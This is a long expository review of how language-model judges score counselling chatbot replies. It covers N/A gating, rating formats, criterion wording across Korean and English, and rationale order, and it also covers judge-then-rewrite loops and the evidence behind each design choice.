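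The gate avoids pointless questions, but a mistake at the start affects the answers that follow. If a user hints at suicide and both the chatbot and the judge miss the hint, the judge records "not relevant" five times and the results don't show the chatbot's failure. Such mistakes could hide many failures. Clinicians gave the worst rating for confirming risk in 144 of 270 cases because the chatbot had not established whether the user was having suicidal thoughts or was currently unsafe.

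Linked answers can also distort measured agreement. Suppose two raters assess 100 conversations, 20 of them without any risk. They recognise those 20 perfectly, but in the other 80 they pick at random among the three remaining ratings on every dimension, so they agree there only by chance. The 20 conversations still produce 100 matching ratings, and the overall kappa is 0.29. Leaving out the four automatic ratings in each of those 20 conversations lowers kappa to 0.09. Linked answers can also reduce measured agreement, because raters who disagree about whether there is any risk may then disagree on all five dimensions.

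To check whether the automatic answers inflated agreement, Bentley and colleagues removed the last four dimensions wherever at least one rater had triggered those answers. They also ran a separate check that accounted for how far apart two ratings were. Agreement among the clinicians, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.77 originally and between 0.76 and 0.81 in the checks. The automatic answers therefore did little to inflate it, perhaps because only about 12% of the clinicians' ratings were "not relevant". Inflation would be more likely in a test set with many risk-free conversations.

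*VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer version that works like a flow chart. The judge receives up to 35 questions, one at a time, and each answer determines the next. Most allow only yes or no, and a few also allow "not relevant". Unlike in Roleplay-doh, yes is usually the bad answer, because the questions ask whether the chatbot did something harmful or neglected something important. Within each dimension, the questions go from the most to the least severe fault. The first yes ends the dimension and sets its rating, and the chatbot is rated "best practice" only if the judge gets through all the questions without finding a fault.

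In early versions, the judge received the entire scoring guide at once, and the researchers could not tell why it had chosen a rating. Now the question that ends the scoring of a dimension identifies the fault. Any lesser faults in that dimension go unrecorded, although Belli and colleagues point out that the judge could be made to ask every question. Bentley and colleagues acknowledge that a different answer to a single item can move a rating from one extreme to the other.

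VERA-MH reports "not relevant" as a share of all conversations, then calculates the shares of the other three ratings among the relevant conversations only, which is equivalent to leaving N/A out of the score. The relevant conversations can differ between dimensions. For example, if a chatbot asks about suicidal thoughts and the user denies having any, guidance to human care is rated "not relevant", while detection of risk is still scored.

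### What other formats keep and lose

Unlike a yes or no, a rating from 1 to 5 can distinguish a clumsy attempt at empathy from no attempt. But a 3 does not identify the fault, and the judge has to decide where each grade begins. On the test set described above, Rao and Callison-Burch found that their judge matched the correct label 87% of the time on a yes-or-no criterion, factual accuracy, and 38% to 58% of the time on four graded ones. Most errors on the graded criteria were small, and 85% to 93% of grades were within one step of the correct label. When near misses earned partial credit, chance-corrected agreement on these criteria ranged from 0.55 to 0.72, compared with 0.64 for factual accuracy. The large gap in exact matches is therefore little evidence of which format is more reliable.

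Behaviour counts are closer to the text, but Kim and colleagues note that the MITI sets no absolute targets for them, only preferred directions, such as more reflections and less persuasion. These directions can also mislead. MI discourages excessive questioning, yet their judge counted an average of 11.07 questions in human counselling sessions labelled high quality and 6.86 in low-quality ones. The MITI also uses ratios, such as reflections to questions, which can have the same problem as a list of N/As. The reply in the running example has one reflection and no questions, so its ratio is undefined.

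Severity categories, as in VERA-MH, separate dangerous replies from awkward ones. But the worst fault determines the rating, so a chatbot that makes one serious mistake gets the same rating as one that makes four. An "allow or revise" verdict, which Kim and colleagues' judge derives from its scores, is enough to decide whether to send a reply but does not show by how much the reply passed or failed.

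### Do judges do better with two grades or with more?

*ResearchRubrics* used macro F1 to measure how well its judges agreed with people. Macro F1 gives each grade equal weight and is 1 for a perfect match. The judges scored 0.72 to 0.76 with two grades and 0.53 to 0.57 with three.

*Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations* (Reese, Haimes and colleagues, 2026) used seven yes-or-no criteria to judge 64 chatbot replies to users with symptoms of psychosis. One criterion was whether the reply validated the user's delusion or hallucination. Two human raters agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.80, and three model judges agreed with the raters' consensus at 0.56 to 0.75. Reese and colleagues contrast this with an earlier study by Park and colleagues, in which judges using a ten-point scale agreed very little with people. But the newer study also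 covered only one condition and used criteria written for it, so its results don't show that the answer format alone improved agreement.

Other results support using more grades. *PersistBench* (2026), which tests whether chatbots misuse what they remember about a user, tried scales of several sizes with three judges, and the judges agreed most on a five-point scale. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had twelve people and six models score the same 150 items from 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The models' average was closest to the people's on the 0 to 5 scale and furthest from it on the 0 to 10 scale. The study did not test yes-or-no scoring and let raters use fractions on every scale, so it varied the range of numbers more than the number of grades.

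*The Format is the Filter* (Gondara, Novikova and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of scoring formats. Three judges scored 15,406 chatbot responses in several formats, including accept or reject, 1 to 5 and 0 to 100, to pick the best of about four responses to each prompt. With accept or reject, two or more responses tied for first place on 77% to 78% of prompts, so the choice between them was random. Such ties occurred on 60% to 66% of prompts with the 1-to-5 scale and 40% to 47% with the 0-to-100 scale.

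Judges used only 33 to 37 of the 101 possible scores on the 0-to-100 scale, mostly multiples of five. Gondara and colleagues measure a scale's effective resolution by dividing 1 by the probability that two randomly chosen responses get the same score. For one judge that probability was 0.143 on the 0-to-100 scale, so the scale worked like one with seven equally used grades. For the same judge, the 1-to-5 scale worked like one with about four equally used grades.

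Two of the three judges picked the best response most often when scoring from 0 to 100, less often from 1 to 5, and least often with accept or reject. The third judge did nearly equally well with the last two formats. GPT-4's scores, not people's preferences, determined which response counted as best. When the team trained models on the selected responses, no format clearly beat another, though the experiment was too small to detect modest differences.

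These findings conflict less than they seem to. Using only two grades leaves little room for disagreement, so verdicts are more consistent, but it also makes it harder to tell replies apart and choose the best one. Gondara and colleagues also tested a single overall accept or reject. A checklist with ten applicable yes-or-no questions has eleven possible totals, so adding up the answers should restore much of the ability to tell replies apart. None of the direct comparisons used counselling replies.

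### When there is nothing to judge

If N/A is not a permitted answer, the judge has to answer yes or no even when the situation a principle covers doesn't arise. On principle (c) in the running example, a yes would credit the counsellor for a question nobody asked, giving a score of 0.80. A no would penalise the counsellor for not asking about suicide when the client hadn't raised it, giving a score of 0.60. It might also lead to a revision in which the counsellor asks about suicide for no reason, which VERA-MH would rate as suboptimal.

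Rating scales usually have no N/A. This matters when researchers test counselling chatbots on simulated clients, because the clients may be too agreeable. *When Clients Stop Following* (2026) found that simulated clients cooperated in more than 70% of turns when general-purpose models acted as counsellors. When clients did resist, these models mostly explained the problem or asked for information instead of engaging with the resistance. The paper concludes that model judges reward fluency and avoidance over real handling of resistance. That conclusion favours the counselling system the paper proposes, but the low rate of resistance is a problem for any judge.

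Suppose a judge rates how well a chatbot handles resistance in twelve sessions. In ten of them the client never resists, and the judge gives each a 4 because the conversation went smoothly. In the other two the client resists, the chatbot responds badly, and the judge gives each a 2. The result is a respectable average of 3.67. If the judge can mark the ten sessions without resistance N/A, the average falls to 2.00. Two sessions are too few to tell us much about how the chatbot handles resistance, but the ten N/As show that this has hardly been tested.

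The MI rating for softening sustain talk has the same weakness, since it concerns the client's arguments against change. Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues (2025) used the rating on simulated sessions in Japanese in *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment*. They acknowledge that the results are interpretable only if the clients voice enough uncertainty and resistance. An N/A option would mark the sessions where they don't, but the skill can be judged only in sessions where clients push back.

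## How the wording of a question changes the verdict

Once a service has decided what a principle means, it still has to choose how to phrase it. Principle (b), for example, could become any of these four criteria:

| Form | Criterion |
|---|---|
| Affirmative | The counsellor asks permission before giving advice. |
| Negated | The counsellor does not give advice without having asked permission. |
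| Conditional | If the client has not asked for advice, the counsellor asks permission before giving any. |
| Exception | The counsellor asks permission before giving advice. This does not apply if the client has asked for advice. |

The first two criteria mean the same thing, and so do the last two, which add the MITI's exception for advice that the client requested. A judge that interprets the criteria correctly should therefore give a reply the same verdict under both versions in each pair. *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* tests whether judges do this.

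### One rule in four forms and two languages

The study uses 12 criteria for counsellors' behaviour, such as naming an emotion the client has expressed or summarising the conversation in the final turn. Each criterion appears in all four forms, in Korean and English. The judge answers "met", "violated" or "not applicable", which correspond to yes, no and N/A.

The judges assessed two sets of Korean dialogues. The first contained 60 emotional-support conversations between crowdworkers, which a model had translated from English. For each conversation, the judge received all 12 criteria together, in one form. The second contained 144 short constructed dialogues, and the judge received one criterion at a time. For each criterion, the counsellor's words stayed the same and one sentence from the client changed, so that the client did not raise the exception, denied it, stated it outright or hinted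 at it.

The researchers used six low-cost models as judges, two each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with reasoning switched off or set as low as possible. They also ran a seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, for reference and kept it out of the main tests. They published their hypotheses and analysis plan before sending the first request.

Agreement between judges from different companies, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.687 with Korean criteria and 0.745 with English ones. It varied with the form of the criterion:

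| Dialogues and language of the criteria | Affirmative | Negated | Conditional | Exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers' conversations, Korean | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Crowdworkers' conversations, English | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Constructed dialogues, Korean | 0.83 | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Constructed dialogues, English | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

Overall, the odds that two judges disagreed were 5.6 times as high for the three complex forms as for the affirmative form. The rate of disagreement rises by a smaller factor than the odds. For example, if two judges disagreed on 5% of affirmative criteria, they would disagree on about 23% of complex ones.

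Some of this drop is to be expected, because a conditional criterion also requires the judge to decide whether the client asked for advice, and the constructed dialogues were designed to make that hard. But a negated criterion gives the judge nothing extra to decide, so the drop there comes from the wording. Language also matters most for negated criteria. With affirmative criteria, agreement on the crowdworkers' conversations was nearly the same in both languages, so a Korean service has little reason to translate them into English.

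Contrary to the researchers' expectations, judges from the same company agreed about as much as judges from different companies (0.697 against 0.687 with Korean criteria, and 0.745 for both with English ones). Also contrary to their expectations, adding one example reply that met the criterion and one that violated it did not close the gap between the languages. On negated criteria in the constructed dialogues, the examples raised agreement from 0.51 to 0.56 in Korean and from 0.78 to 0.85 in English.

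### Why a changed verdict proves an error

When two criteria had the same meaning but different wording, the same judge gave different verdicts on the same dialogue in 11% to 15% of cases, depending on the pair of wordings and the language. At least one of the two verdicts must be wrong in each of these cases, so at least 5.5% to 7.5% of all the verdicts compared were wrong. This minimum can be calculated without deciding which verdict was wrong. The true figure may be much higher, because the comparison misses cases where the judge gave the same wrong verdict for both wordings. Some of the differences probably reflect the variation that appears when a judge gets the same prompt twice, but those are errors too.

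The argument depends on the criteria being equivalent. If a counsellor never gives advice, a judge might mark the affirmative version of (b) as not applicable and the negated version as met, since the counsellor gave no advice without permission. Such a flip suggests an unclear instruction about N/A more than a misread dialogue.

In other cases the mistake is plain. In one constructed dialogue, the counsellor's last turn summarises the conversation. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered "met" to both English versions of the criterion and to the affirmative Korean one. The negated Korean version required, in translation, that the counsellor not finish the final turn without summarising. The judge answered "violated" because the counsellor did summarise. It had applied the rule backwards, but its description of the dialogue was correct, so a supervisor who read only the rationale would not have noticed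 the error. For this criterion, the researchers found 25 cases in which a judge's verdict changed between the Korean versions but not between the English ones. In 23 of them, the negated Korean version produced the verdict that differed from the other three.

Some judges are much more sensitive to wording than others. On the constructed dialogues with Korean criteria, Claude Sonnet 5.5 changed its verdict with the wording in 3.8% of cases and GPT-5.4 nano in 24.3%. Claude Opus 5.5 changed its verdict between affirmative and negated versions in 3.5% of cases in Korean and never in English. Opus is a larger model and also reasoned before answering, so the comparison doesn't show whether size or reasoning helped.

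No human labelled any of the dialogues, so the study measures consistency and not accuracy. It also can't show whether Korean readers would have trouble with the same negated sentences. Claude drafted all the materials, including the criteria, the constructed dialogues and the translations, and no person reviewed them before the judges saw them. Two of the six judges were also Claude models, which may partly explain Sonnet's low flip rate. It doesn't explain the language gap, which widened from 0.058 to 0.085 when the researchers left the Claude judges out.

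### Reversing the criterion

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) changed the meaning of criteria. They first trained a small classifier to predict a judge's verdicts from the text of the criterion, without the reply. On HealthBench's medical criteria, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on met and on unmet criteria) was 80% to 88%, where guessing gives 50%. Words such as "not" and "fail" were associated with negative verdicts.

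That result doesn't prove that the judge ignored the replies, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. Replies will fail a criterion that requires an exact drug dose more often than one that requires general advice, whoever is judging. Bagaria and colleagues recognised this and ran two further tests.

In one test, the judge assessed two replies to the same message, one written to meet the criterion and one written to break it. The verdict changed in the right direction for 186 of 493 pairs, stayed the same for 219 and changed in the wrong direction for 88. In the other test, the judge assessed the same reply against the original criterion and its opposite. The verdict reversed in only 16.8% of cases for replies from one model and 32.2% for replies from another. Mostly the judge answered no to both criteria. Both answers can be right, for instance when a reply neither recommends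 a drug nor advises against it, but that is unlikely to explain so many cases.

The judge was Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, and newer models of similar size are much better at this work. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 judges with human labels on long research reports. Llama-3.1-8B, also from 2024, had a balanced accuracy of 51.6%, barely better than guessing, while the newer Qwen3.5-9B reached 88.1%. The failure rates Bagaria and colleagues found probably don't carry over to current judges, but a service can easily run the same test on its own judge.

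### Literal and intended readings

Suppose the client in the running example adds, "Some nights I'd rather not wake up," and the counsellor still only recommends the support group. Principle (c) requires the counsellor to ask directly about safety if the client mentions thoughts of suicide. Whether it applies here depends on whether the client's remark counts as mentioning such thoughts.

Read literally, (c) does not apply, because the client has not mentioned suicide and may only be describing exhaustion, so the answer is N/A. But whoever wrote (c) almost certainly meant it to cover remarks like this one, because people often hint at suicidal thoughts instead of stating them. On the intended reading, (c) applies and the answer is no, because the counsellor has not asked about safety. If the judge's other answers stay the same, the reply scores 0.75 on the literal reading and 0.60 on the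 intended one. More importantly, on the literal reading the judge does not flag the missing question about safety.

*Same Rule, Different Verdicts* includes 36 constructed dialogues in which the client only hints at the exception, so that the two readings lead to different verdicts. Depending on the judge, 43% to 92% of verdicts followed the literal reading. GPT-5.4 nano was literal about 90% of the time and the two Gemini models about half the time. In these dialogues, a literal judge enforces a rule that the writer meant to waive. With (c), it wrongly waives the rule instead.

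Some judges apply rules too widely. Peng and colleagues found that GPT-5.4, when checking transcripts of coding sessions, often treated optional or untriggered conditions as requirements. A judge that does this might fail a counsellor on (c) just because a client said they were tired.

Telling a judge in general terms to be strict or flexible does not reliably fix the problem. When Peng and colleagues told judges to accept a criterion only if the transcript satisfied it explicitly and completely, one judge's balanced accuracy rose by 11.8 points and another's fell by 9.2. Writing the intended reading into the question, with an example that counts and one that doesn't, is safer. For (c), the prompt could specify that "I'd rather not wake up" counts and "I could sleep for a week" does not. A broad condition will cause some false alarms, but VERA-MH rates an unnecessary question about safety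 as a much smaller fault than a missing one.

### Whether the rationale comes first

A language model writes its output piece by piece, each piece depending on what it has already written, so a written rationale can influence the verdict only if it comes first. Louie and colleagues' prompt for judging simulated clients' replies has the model give all its answers before justifying any of them, so the justifications cannot affect the answers. The same judge must also answer conditional and negated questions, which the rewriting rules produce.

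In *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, having the judges write a one-sentence rationale before each verdict raised agreement between companies from 0.55 to 0.64 with Korean criteria and from 0.71 to 0.78 with English ones. The judges they were compared with gave no rationale, so this comparison doesn't show how well judges do when they write the rationale after the verdict.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, compared all three arrangements, using two open models to judge medical and scientific answers. They found that giving the verdict before the critique was the most accurate arrangement in five of eight settings, and suggest that a weak judge may write a mistaken critique and then follow it. But judges that gave the verdict first were also more likely to answer yes than those that wrote the critique first, so they missed more of the faults.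 For a service that checks replies before clients see them, the gain in accuracy does not justify missing more faults. The correct answers in this study came from a majority vote of three stronger models, not from people.

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that removing the explanation that came before the verdict generally made judges worse on easier material. On harder material, weaker judges often got much worse, while a few of the strongest held steady or improved slightly.

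Asking for the rationale before the verdict is the better default for counselling. It did better than no rationale in the only one of these studies that used counselling dialogues, and judges seem to miss more faults when they give the verdict first. Both orders are worth testing with a small judge. The order should matter less for a model that reasons privately before it writes any output.

### Question order and many questions in one call

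Sending the judge the whole list of questions at once takes less computation, but its answer to one question can then affect the next. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, had six open models score stories on six criteria and summaries on four, and changed only the order in which the prompt listed the criteria. The order had a statistically significant effect in 58 of 60 combinations of judge and criterion. The difference in score between a criterion's best and worst positions averaged 0.21 to 0.53 points on a scale from 1 to 5, depending on the judge and the texts, and was at most 0.80. Averaging scores over several orders brought them closer to people's scores in six of twelve comparisons, and random orders worked about as well as balanced ones. The judges gave scores without explanations, so the effect may be smaller when they justify each answer.

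An earlier question sometimes improves the answer to a later one. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), judges rated explanations of why someone's request had been denied. GPT-6 Luna's ratings of overall quality were better at telling good explanations from bad when it had first answered whether acting on the explanation would work. Its AUROC, the chance that it rates a good explanation above a bad one, was 0.94 with both questions and 0.89 with the quality question alone. But the holistic question is meant to catch what the checklist missed, so letting the earlier answers influence it defeats its purpose.

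The evidence is mixed on whether putting all the criteria in one call lowers accuracy. Zhang and colleagues found that it did in seven of eight settings. The smaller of their two judges also gave more yes answers, especially to questions in the first half of the list, while the larger one changed much less. Peng and colleagues found small and inconsistent effects for research reports averaging about 7,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). But on coding transcripts averaging about 49,000 tokens, every judge they tested lost accuracy once a call contained four or five criteria, often by more than ten points.

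*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* made the same comparison with three judges from 2026 and human labels on nine sets of shorter texts. Only 4 of the 27 differences in accuracy were statistically significant, and batching improved accuracy in two of those and reduced it in the other two. None of the six comparisons on yes-or-no criteria showed a difference large enough to matter. Whether batching affects accuracy seems to depend on the length of the text and the strength of the judge. A current judge that reads one counselling reply and a few earlier turns can probably answer half a dozen questions in one call, whereas a judge of whole sessions may need separate calls. In the same study, judging each criterion in a separate call took 4.9 times as many requests but cost only 1.2 to 1.8 times as much.

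### Rules for drafting the questions

The best-supported rule is to phrase each question affirmatively. This conflicts with the Roleplay-doh rule that yes must always be the good answer, which turns bans into negated questions. To enforce a ban on metaphors, for example, the service can ask whether the reply contains one and have the scoring program count yes as a fault, as it is for most of VERA-MH's questions. The gain may be smaller than the Korean results suggest, because the negated criteria there were mostly double negatives, which are harder than a plain "not". With this wording, a judge that leans towards yes will also report faults that aren't there, but when replies are checked before they are sent, that is better than missing real faults.

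A condition is easier to check as a gate, with a question of its own. None of these studies compared split and unsplit conditions directly, but a split question shows at once whether two judges disagree about the situation or about the reply. Three of the questions from the running example could be redrafted like this:

| First draft | Second draft |
|---|---|
| Does the reply avoid diagnostic terms? | Does the reply contain a diagnostic term? (Yes is a fault.) |
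| Does the reply give advice? If so, does the counsellor ask permission first? | Does the reply give advice? If the answer is yes, the program then asks: Did the counsellor ask permission before giving it? |
| Does the client mention thoughts of suicide? If so, does the reply ask directly about safety? | Does the client say anything that could indicate a wish to die, such as not wanting to wake up? If the answer is yes, the program then asks: Does the reply ask directly about safety? |

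The questions about suicide should go in their own calls, because a mistake there is far worse than having to make extra requests. The holistic question should also go in a separate call. The other questions can share one call. If the service averages several runs, the order of those questions should change from run to run.

Before relying on the list, the service can write a second version of each question with the same meaning and run both on a few dozen replies, which don't need to be labelled. If the verdicts often differ between the two versions, the question needs rewording or a stronger judge.

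## Rewriting the reply after a no

When a judge checks replies before the client sees them, a no does more than lower a score. It starts a rewrite. The loop has four steps:

1. A model drafts a reply.
2. The judge answers the criterion questions about the draft.
3. If any answer is no, a model rewrites the reply, guided by the failed questions and the judge's justifications.
4. The loop stops when no answer is no, or after a fixed number of revisions.

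In the running example, the judge answered no to (b) because the counsellor recommended a support group without asking permission. A revised reply might be: "You sound worn out and fed up with being told what to do. I have one idea that has helped other people. Would you like to hear it?" The counsellor now asks permission and waits for the client's answer before recommending the group.

If the rewrite holds back the advice, the answer on (b) becomes yes or N/A, depending on how the service defines applicability, and neither answer triggers another rewrite. But a reply that said only "That sounds exhausting" would also avoid a no on (b). Because a writer can get rid of a no by removing whatever the principle is about, a service should check how often its revisions turn a no into an N/A. If this happens often, the counsellor may have stopped offering help.

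The judge should also answer every question again after a rewrite, not just the one that failed. A revision that began "You sound depressed" would name a feeling but might break the ban on diagnostic terms.

### Where the loop comes from

The idea has two main sources. In Constitutional AI, which Bai and colleagues published in 2022, a model criticises its own answers against written principles and revises them. Developers then train the model on the results, so the rewriting happens before anyone uses the trained model. In Self-Refine, which Madaan and colleagues published in 2023, a model repeatedly criticises and revises its answer as it works, without further training. Louie and colleagues took the written principles from Constitutional AI and the rewriting of each reply from Self-Refine.

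*LLM self-critique for task-oriented text generation* (Bøe, 2023), a student dissertation, describes an early two-model version of this loop for writing pleas for leniency in court. One model checked a plea against a single principle. If the plea broke it, a second model rewrote the plea before the first moved on to the next principle. This keeps each prompt short, but a later rewrite can undo an earlier one. Bøe concluded that none of the models tested could reliably produce good pleas. In one case, a plea credited the defendant with voluntary work they had not done. A small model acting as critic found nothing untrue in it, and because of this false yes, the loop left the claim in the plea.

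### One model or two

The same four steps can run in three ways.

| Design | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One model, one call: the verdicts and the revision come out together | Cheap and fast | The revision goes out unjudged, and no program can step in between verdict and rewrite |
| One model, separate calls | A program can read the verdicts, ignore some of them and send the revision back for checking | The writer and the judge are likely to miss the same faults |
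| A separate judge | The judge may notice what the writer missed | Two models to run and test, and the writer may not act on the feedback |

Roleplay-doh combines the first two. GPT-4 drafts the simulated client's reply in one call and writes the criterion questions in another. A third call produces both the verdicts and the revision. Louie and colleagues gave question writing its own call because long inputs made the model's answers less reliable. *PAIR-SAFE* has a separate judge.

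### Rewriting simulated clients' replies

In testing, the Roleplay-doh model tended to make replies wordier and more coherent than a distressed client's would be, or just to paraphrase the faulty reply. Louie and colleagues therefore told it not to add length or coherence unless a criterion required it, and allowed it to depart a long way from the original. If the model cannot write a better reply, it returns the old one.

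The prompt also included an instruction to show the client's emotions indirectly and avoid stating them. That suits a simulated client, but a service that copied the prompt for its counsellors would have to remove the instruction, because principle (a) requires the counsellor to name the feeling.

Louie and colleagues tested the method on 40 turns from their study, each with a known kind of error in the simulated client's reply. They compared the full method with the plain draft and with three reduced versions. One version left out the step that turns principles into questions, another left out the added questions about relevance and specific faults, and the third used a single prompt to check the reply against the original principles and rewrite it. Three counsellors ranked the replies without knowing which version had produced them, and the majority decided.

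| Full method against the plain draft, 40 error cases | Better | Tied | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following the principles | 35% (14) | 60% (24) | 5% (2) |
| Consistency with the client's description and the conversation | 35% (14) | 55% (22) | 10% (4) |
| Overall | 30% (12) | 55% (22) | 15% (6) |

The full method rarely did harm here, and it clearly helped with following the principles. The overall result is weaker, because a split at least as uneven as 12 to 6 would turn up about a quarter of the time if the two versions were equally good. More than half the comparisons were ties, even though something had gone wrong in every case.

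Awkward replies fell from six (15%) to one (2.5%). Without the added questions, the rate stayed at 15%, which suggests that the questions caused most of the drop.

The single-prompt version mostly tied with the plain draft. Like the full method, it judges and rewrites in one call, but it lacks the criterion questions. The comparison therefore supports writing criterion questions, but is little evidence about how many calls to use.

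Errors are less common in ordinary use. On 50 turns picked at random, all the versions produced the same reply in 34. Counting those as ties, the full method followed the principles better than the plain draft in 14% of turns and worse in 4%, and its reply was better overall in 18% and worse in 4%. None of the replies was awkward. The loop therefore made few changes when most drafts were already sound, which is what a service would want.

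The counsellors agreed only modestly when they ranked the full method's replies for following the principles, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.21 on the error cases and 0.23 on the random turns. GPT-4 wrote all of these replies in 2024 as simulated clients. Even if rewriting makes a simulated client more believable, that isn't evidence that the same procedure would make a counsellor more helpful.

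### Rewriting counsellors' replies

Kim and colleagues tested the loop on replies from a model acting as counsellor to simulated clients. Their judge's thresholds come from 259 real counselling sessions that human annotators had labelled as high or low quality. For each dimension, the threshold is the midpoint between the two groups' average scores. For partnership, the averages were 3.69 and 2.11, so a reply needs about 2.9 to pass. When a conversation in the experiment was based on one of these sessions, the researchers left that session out of the calculation.

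The judge reads the four most recent turns. If the reply misses the threshold for a dimension, the writer receives a prepared text about that dimension with two worked examples and revises the reply once. The writer revised 32.67% of replies with this judge, compared with 0.39% with a generic judge.

Kim and colleagues validated the judge before using it. On each of the four global ratings, it scored the high-quality sessions more than a point higher on average than the low-quality ones. A clinician co-author also coded 50 of the sessions. The judge's global ratings put these in much the same order as the clinician's, with rank correlations of 0.71 to 0.78 (1 means an identical order). For the share of reflections that add meaning to what the client said, the correlation was only 0.21. Rank correlation also does not measure leniency, because a judge that rated every session a point too high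 would keep the same order.

Both of those checks used whole sessions, averaging 42 turns, but in the loop the judge assesses single replies. The third check used single replies from the CounselBench benchmark. Good replies again got higher global ratings than poor ones. But the judge counted about as much persuasion in the good replies (0.55 instances on average) as in the poor ones (0.51), and its counts of questions and complex reflections didn't distinguish them either. The benchmark's labels don't come from MI, so the counts may be correct. Still, these results are weak support for rewriting replies partly because of such counts.

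#### What the judge's own scores show

With GPT-6 Sol as the writer, the loop raised the average partnership score from 4.55 without a judge to 4.97, and the average empathy score from 4.63 to 4.90. The counsellor sought collaboration and emphasised the client's autonomy more than twice as often per turn. Persuasion was almost absent without the judge and did not fall, although the paper lists it among the behaviours that fell. Partnership scores also rose significantly with each of the other four writers.

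The judge that prompted the revisions also produced these scores, so a writer that follows its instructions will score better whether or not the replies improve. In some cases the writer seems to have overshot. The judge found an average of 0.88 reflections per question in high-quality human sessions. The model was already at 1.19 without a judge, and the loop raised this to 5.62 while halving the number of questions. The judge's rating for cultivating change talk fell significantly with Llama 3.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as writers.

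The prepared feedback probably explains this. When a reply has too many questions relative to its reflections, the writer has to replace at least one question with a statement. When a reply has too little affirmation or collaboration, the writer is not allowed to add any questions in the revision. But open questions are one of the main ways to get clients to voice their own reasons for changing.

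#### What people thought of the revisions

In one of two checks that did not depend on the judge, sixty mental health professionals gave 420 ratings of original and revised replies. The revised replies scored higher on six of seven scales, with empathy rising from 4.09 to 4.37 and safety from 4.03 to 4.43. Scores on the seventh, medical advice, did not differ significantly. This is the best evidence that rewriting improves counsellors' replies. But the professionals rated one reply at a time, so they could not see whether a warmer reply led to a shallower conversation.

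The clinician co-author compared 48 replies before and after revision, and found that 30 had improved, 8 were much the same and 10 were worse. In one of the 10, the client felt motivated to track their blood glucose. The original reply ended by asking what changes the client was considering. The revision praised the client's commitment and offered to explore options "at your pace", but asked nothing.

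If those 48 pairs are typical, and the loop revises a third of replies, it improves about 20% of all the counsellor's replies and makes about 7% worse. That ratio is decent for questions of style but would not be for questions of safety. Kim and colleagues say their system is not designed for crises.

#### More than one revision

Kim and colleagues also allowed up to four revisions and counted how many conversations reached a quality threshold well below the average for good human sessions.

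| Revisions | Conversations above the threshold | Share of the remaining failures that now passed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.0% | |
| 1 | 77.3% | 27% |
| 2 | 83.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 86.7% | 17% |
| 4 | 87.8% | 9% |

The researchers conclude that one revision captures most of the benefit. Average scores support this, since none rose significantly after the first revision. The pass rates support it less well, because the second revision turned as large a share of failing conversations into passes as the first did. Averages can hide this gain because only failing conversations were revised again. But a conversation that gets several attempts may pass by luck, and the researchers found that later revisions added more generic phrasing. A limit of one or two revisions seems reasonable, and there is little reason to allow four.

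### Training on the revisions instead

A developer can also do the rewriting in advance, as in Constitutional AI. Lyu, Song and colleagues (2025) did this for mental health in *Domain-Specific Constitutional AI*, using a very small model, Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters. The model answered messages from a set of counselling conversations, criticised its answers against four principles and revised them. After training on the revisions, it compared pairs of its answers, and the researchers used its preferences for a second round of training.

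One experiment tested how specific the principles should be. One version of the model was trained on general wording, such as "Ensure access to critical resources". Another was trained on specific wording, which named the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline for the same principle. Trained evaluators then scored replies to 100 messages out of 10 on each of five guidelines.

| Model | Total out of 50 | Responding consistently in critical situations, out of 10 | Providing crisis resources, out of 10 |
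|---|---|---|---|
| No principles | 13.74 | 1.06 | 1.13 |
| General principles | 18.29 | 1.78 | 1.58 |
| No principles, three times the size | 19.92 | 2.02 | 1.86 |
| Specific principles | 24.08 | 2.69 | 2.91 |

Specific wording worked better, and it made up for a threefold difference in size. When Lyu and colleagues restored the general wording for only the two principles on professional help and crisis resources, the total dropped to 19.45. But even the best model scored under 3 out of 10 on both crisis guidelines, although one of its principles was to include crisis resources, so such a model is not safe to rely on in a crisis.

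The study did not compare training with rewriting at the time of the reply. The two can be used together. A better-trained writer leaves fewer faults for the judge to find, but training does not check the particular reply that is about to reach a client.

### Can a model correct itself?

A model that both writes and judges a reply has to find faults in text it has just produced. In 2023, Huang and colleagues argued in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that models often fail to do this on reasoning tasks unless they get outside information. Some earlier successes had relied on such information, such as being told which answers were wrong. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) reviews later work that separates finding a mistake from repairing one whose location is known. Most of the recent evidence fits this distinction.

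Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *RefineBench*, gave 34 models 1,000 difficult problems, from mathematics to law, each with a checklist of about ten yes-or-no items. An answer passed only if it met every item. The models had up to five turns, with varying amounts of help:

| Model | First answer | After revising without help | After seeing the whole checklist | After hearing which items failed |
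|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 31.3% | 75.8% | 94.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.7% | 4.6% | 48.2% | 69.7% |

The models were far better at fixing faults than at finding them. When they received only half of the checklist items as feedback, they mostly fixed those and left the rest alone. Telling a model which specific items the judge marked "no" therefore seems much more useful than a general request to improve.

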